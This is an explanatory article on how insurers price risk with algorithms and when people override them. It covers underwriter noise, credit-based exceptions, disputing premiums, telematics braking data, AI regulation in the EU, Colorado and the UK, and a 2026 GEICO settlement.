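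Removing sex also made one of their machine-learning models less stable, so small differences between customers could change the price a lot. A customer who compares her quote with a neighbour's would have good reason to complain. To choose from the front, Boonen and colleagues use a formula that favours options close to the best result on each objective and far from the worst, and they report that it gives a balanced compromise. But such formulas have the rescaling problem described earlier, so an insurer should show its regulator the front as well as the option the formula selects.

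### When underwriters and agents depart from the model

An underwriter may know something that isn't in the model's data, such as that a warehouse has just installed sprinklers. She can then adjust the price, change the terms or refuse to quote. The field evidence gives little reason to trust unlimited discretion, though most of it concerns people's own pricing judgements rather than their corrections to an AI.

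In Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Daniel Kahneman described a test in which about 50 specialists at an insurer priced the same realistic cases of fraud cover for financial firms. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports that in an audit of this kind, underwriters' prices for identical policies differed by a median of 55%. Senior executives in various industries had expected about 10%. If two prices average $10,000, a 55% difference could mean that one underwriter asks for $7,250 and the other for $12,750.

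Underwriters probably disagree less about pricing ordinary car insurance. Still, a customer who wins an appeal to a second underwriter may simply have found a more generous one. An insurer can check for this by having two underwriters independently price a sample of appeals.

*Behavioral Professionals* (Rubinstein, 2023) uses eight years of data from a large Israeli commercial vehicle insurer that was free to charge any price. Each month, analysts recommended whether to renew expiring policies on the same terms, and underwriters dealt with the customers. Over a truck's first ten years, claims as a share of the vehicle's value rose by more than five percentage points, but premiums rose by less than one. Trucks with a recent claim were 12 percentage points more likely to have another, but their premiums hardly changed.

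The analysts recommended withdrawing cover, rather than raising the price, for almost half of the policies they thought the insurer shouldn't renew unchanged. They also gave too much weight to recent claims, which had almost no predictive value beyond the customer's full history. This mainly hurt people with one old vehicle, because a single accident dominates a short record but barely affects the record of a fleet of 100. Premiums rose moderately after Rubinstein told managers about the mispricing, which suggests that regular feedback would help. Insurers should also count refusals as overrides and ask whether a higher price would have been enough.

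Discretion can raise profits without helping customers. Phillips and colleagues studied a US car lender that let dealers adjust its listed interest rates. They estimate that the adjustments raised profits by about 11%, and that setting prices centrally with better data could have added up to 20% more. The gain came from charging each borrower closer to the most they would accept. The study covered loans rather than insurance, but an insurer that judged its agents by profit alone would reward them for overcharging people who don't shop around. Car lenders have also faced class actions claiming that discretion led to discrimination.

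The evidence on unequal treatment by insurance agents is mixed. For *Testing for Discrimination in Home Insurance*, testers asked agents in New York and Phoenix for quotes on similar homes in white and mostly Black or Hispanic neighbourhoods. Only one of ten key measures showed a significant difference consistent with discrimination. With ten independent measures and the usual 5% threshold, at least one such result would occur by chance about 40% of the time. But HUD, the US housing department, warns that the study covered only first-time buyers in moderate-income neighbourhoods and only the first stage of getting insurance.

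Quotes also don't show which customers an agent never approached. The Consumer Federation of America (2023), an advocacy group, describes a case that Maryland's insurance regulator brought against Erie Insurance. According to the group, the company's incentives encouraged agents to choose customers subjectively and discouraged them from selling policies in mostly Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods. This is one side's account, and later proceedings may have changed the outcome.

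### Exceptions for extraordinary life events

American insurers often use credit history to predict claims, although some states, including California, ban this for car insurance. Divorce or unemployment can damage someone's credit without making them a worse driver. A model law from the National Council of Insurance Legislators, which many states have adopted in some form, therefore requires insurers to make reasonable exceptions on request. The qualifying events include a declared disaster, serious illness, a death in the immediate family, divorce, identity theft, military deployment overseas, and involuntary unemployment lasting three months or more.

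Suppose a woman misses payments during four months out of work, and her premium rises from $1,200 to $1,450. She sends the insurer her redundancy letter, and the underwriter recalculates the price as if her credit were neutral. This override is well designed because the acceptable reasons are set in advance, she can prove hers with a document, and the underwriter changes only one input, so another underwriter should reach the same price.

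The exception only helps a policyholder who knows about it and asks. Insurers could fix this by mentioning it whenever credit raises a premium. The exception also does nothing for someone whose credit has always been poor because of low wages, since she has no event to report.

### Disputing a premium

In the United States, a customer may not know that her credit raised her premium until she receives an *adverse-action notice*. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires insurers to send one when they charge more because of a report from a credit agency or a similar company. The notice names the agency, so she can get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors. The agency normally has 30 days to investigate. If it corrects the report, the model law requires the insurer to recalculate her premium and refund up to a year's overpayment.

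In *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that the duty to notify also covers first-time customers. But it compared the premium with what the customer would have paid if the insurer had ignored her credit, not with the best available price. If she would pay $1,000 with her credit ignored and $800 with excellent credit, but is charged $950, she gets no notice, even if a mistake in her report is costing her $150. Customers therefore have reason to check their reports before buying a policy, whether or not they get a notice.

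Correct data may still lead to a bad decision. Property Insurance Coverage Law (2026), a law blog, notes that outside vendors may score a roof's condition, but the insurer's rules often determine whether it refuses the customer or charges her more. A homeowner therefore needs to see both the score and the rule. If the score comes from a photograph taken before she replaced the roof, she can send the builder's invoice. If the insurer refuses every roof over 15 years old, an invoice for a careful repair may not help, and she has to argue for an exception or find another insurer.

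A British customer can complain to the insurer, which generally has eight weeks to reply, and then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The ombudsman can find that the insurer relied on wrong facts or treated the customer differently from similar customers, but generally lets insurers decide how much to charge for a risk. In the United States, state insurance departments take complaints.

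California lets the public challenge the rates themselves. Under Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, home and car insurers need the state's approval before they change their rates. Consumer groups can take part in the proceedings, and if they contribute substantially, the insurer may have to pay the groups' reasonable costs. This process suits objections to a weight in the pricing model, because one customer can rarely prove that a weight is wrong.

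The long dispute over car insurance prices in minority neighbourhoods is an example. According to ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices*, the Consumer Federation of America found in 2015 that premiums in predominantly African-American neighbourhoods were 70% higher on average than elsewhere. An insurers' association replied that rates were "color-blind and solely based on risk". Testing that statement requires data from many neighbourhoods. Even if prices matched average claims in all of them, they could still involve proxy discrimination, as the two districts show.

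### When braking raises the price

Some car insurers price by how people drive, using data from a phone app, a plug-in device or the car itself. They may record mileage, speed, the time of day and hard braking. Hard braking can be a useful predictor because people who follow too closely brake hard more often, but good drivers also sometimes brake hard to avoid a crash.

Suppose the app records hard braking whenever a car loses more than 7 mph in a second. A driver travelling at 30 mph needs about 29 metres to stop without triggering it. If a child runs out 20 metres ahead, she has to brake harder than that to avoid hitting him. She will surely do so, but a driver who has just lost a discount may hesitate to brake at the next amber light, which would increase the risk that the insurer meant to reduce.

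Insurers can reduce this problem by judging drivers over thousands of miles, so that one emergency hardly matters. They can also measure following distance directly if the car has the sensors. Drivers should be able to see each recorded event and add an explanation or dashcam footage. An underwriter who accepts the explanation can remove the event.

That procedure also works if the app recorded a journey she took as a passenger. It doesn't help a nurse whose premium rises because she drives home at 3 a.m. The record is correct, and night driving may well be riskier. But she can't choose her shifts, so the higher price makes her cover less affordable without giving her a useful incentive. She needs someone to reconsider how much weight the model gives to night driving.

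Drivers may not know such a record exists. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors (GM) of selling data on people's driving, including hard braking, without proper consent. Some of it went to consumer reporting agencies, whose reports insurers used. The commission proposed banning GM from giving such data to those agencies for five years. If an insurer uses an agency's driving report, the customer can request a copy and dispute errors, as with a credit report.

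### The current rules

The EU's AI Act classes AI that assesses and prices individuals' risks in life and health insurance as high-risk (Annex III, point 5(c)), Funds Europe reports. Once the postponed rules apply, the Act's requirements on human oversight and explanation will therefore cover a diabetes model that sets life insurance premiums, but not a motor insurance model that bases premiums on hard braking. Insurers will also have to assess how a life or health pricing system affects people's fundamental rights before they use it.

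In August 2025, the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, published an opinion explaining to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI (EIOPA, 2025). According to the Actuarial Association of Europe (2025), the opinion covers AI systems that the AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk. These would include motor pricing systems. The opinion introduces no new rules, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *EIOPA publishes opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025). A driver who disputes a premium must therefore rely mainly on existing insurance, data protection and discrimination law.

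A 2021 Colorado law, SB 21-169, bars insurers from using outside consumer data and algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and other protected characteristics. The state's regulator wrote governance rules for life insurers, which took effect in 2023, and extended them to private car and health insurers in October 2025. The rules require insurers to document and oversee their models and to have a process for answering consumers' complaints about them.

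Since January 2022, the UK has barred home and motor insurers from quoting a renewing customer more than they would quote an equivalent new customer through the same sales channel. Insurers used to profit by attracting people with low first-year prices and then charging those who stayed more each year. Premiums can still rise when expected claims rise, and people who switched every year have probably lost some bargains. A renewing customer can roughly check their price by asking the same insurer for a new quote with identical details.

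None of these rules on price would have solved the problem behind a recent agreement between Pennsylvania's attorney general and the car insurer GEICO. The attorney general announced the agreement on 22 May 2026, after a new customer in West Philadelphia complained (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *AG Sunday and GEICO Agree on Improvements to Remedy Customer Confusion*, 2026). GEICO reviews new policies in their first 60 days, and a tool with AI features had selected hers for further checks. The company demanded more documents and threatened to cancel the policy. She thought she had sent what it wanted, and the state alleged that GEICO's final message didn't make clear that her documents were inadequate. GEICO cancelled the policy, and she drove uninsured without knowing it.

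GEICO agreed to follow the state insurance department's guidance on AI, give selected customers an extra week to send documents, accept one proof of residence instead of two, and train its staff to explain the requirements clearly. It did not admit in the settlement that it broke the law. These changes deal well with the missing notice, which did the most harm. But the announcement mentions no duty to tell customers why the tool selected them, so a customer who suspects that her neighbourhood or income was the reason would have little to base a challenge on.
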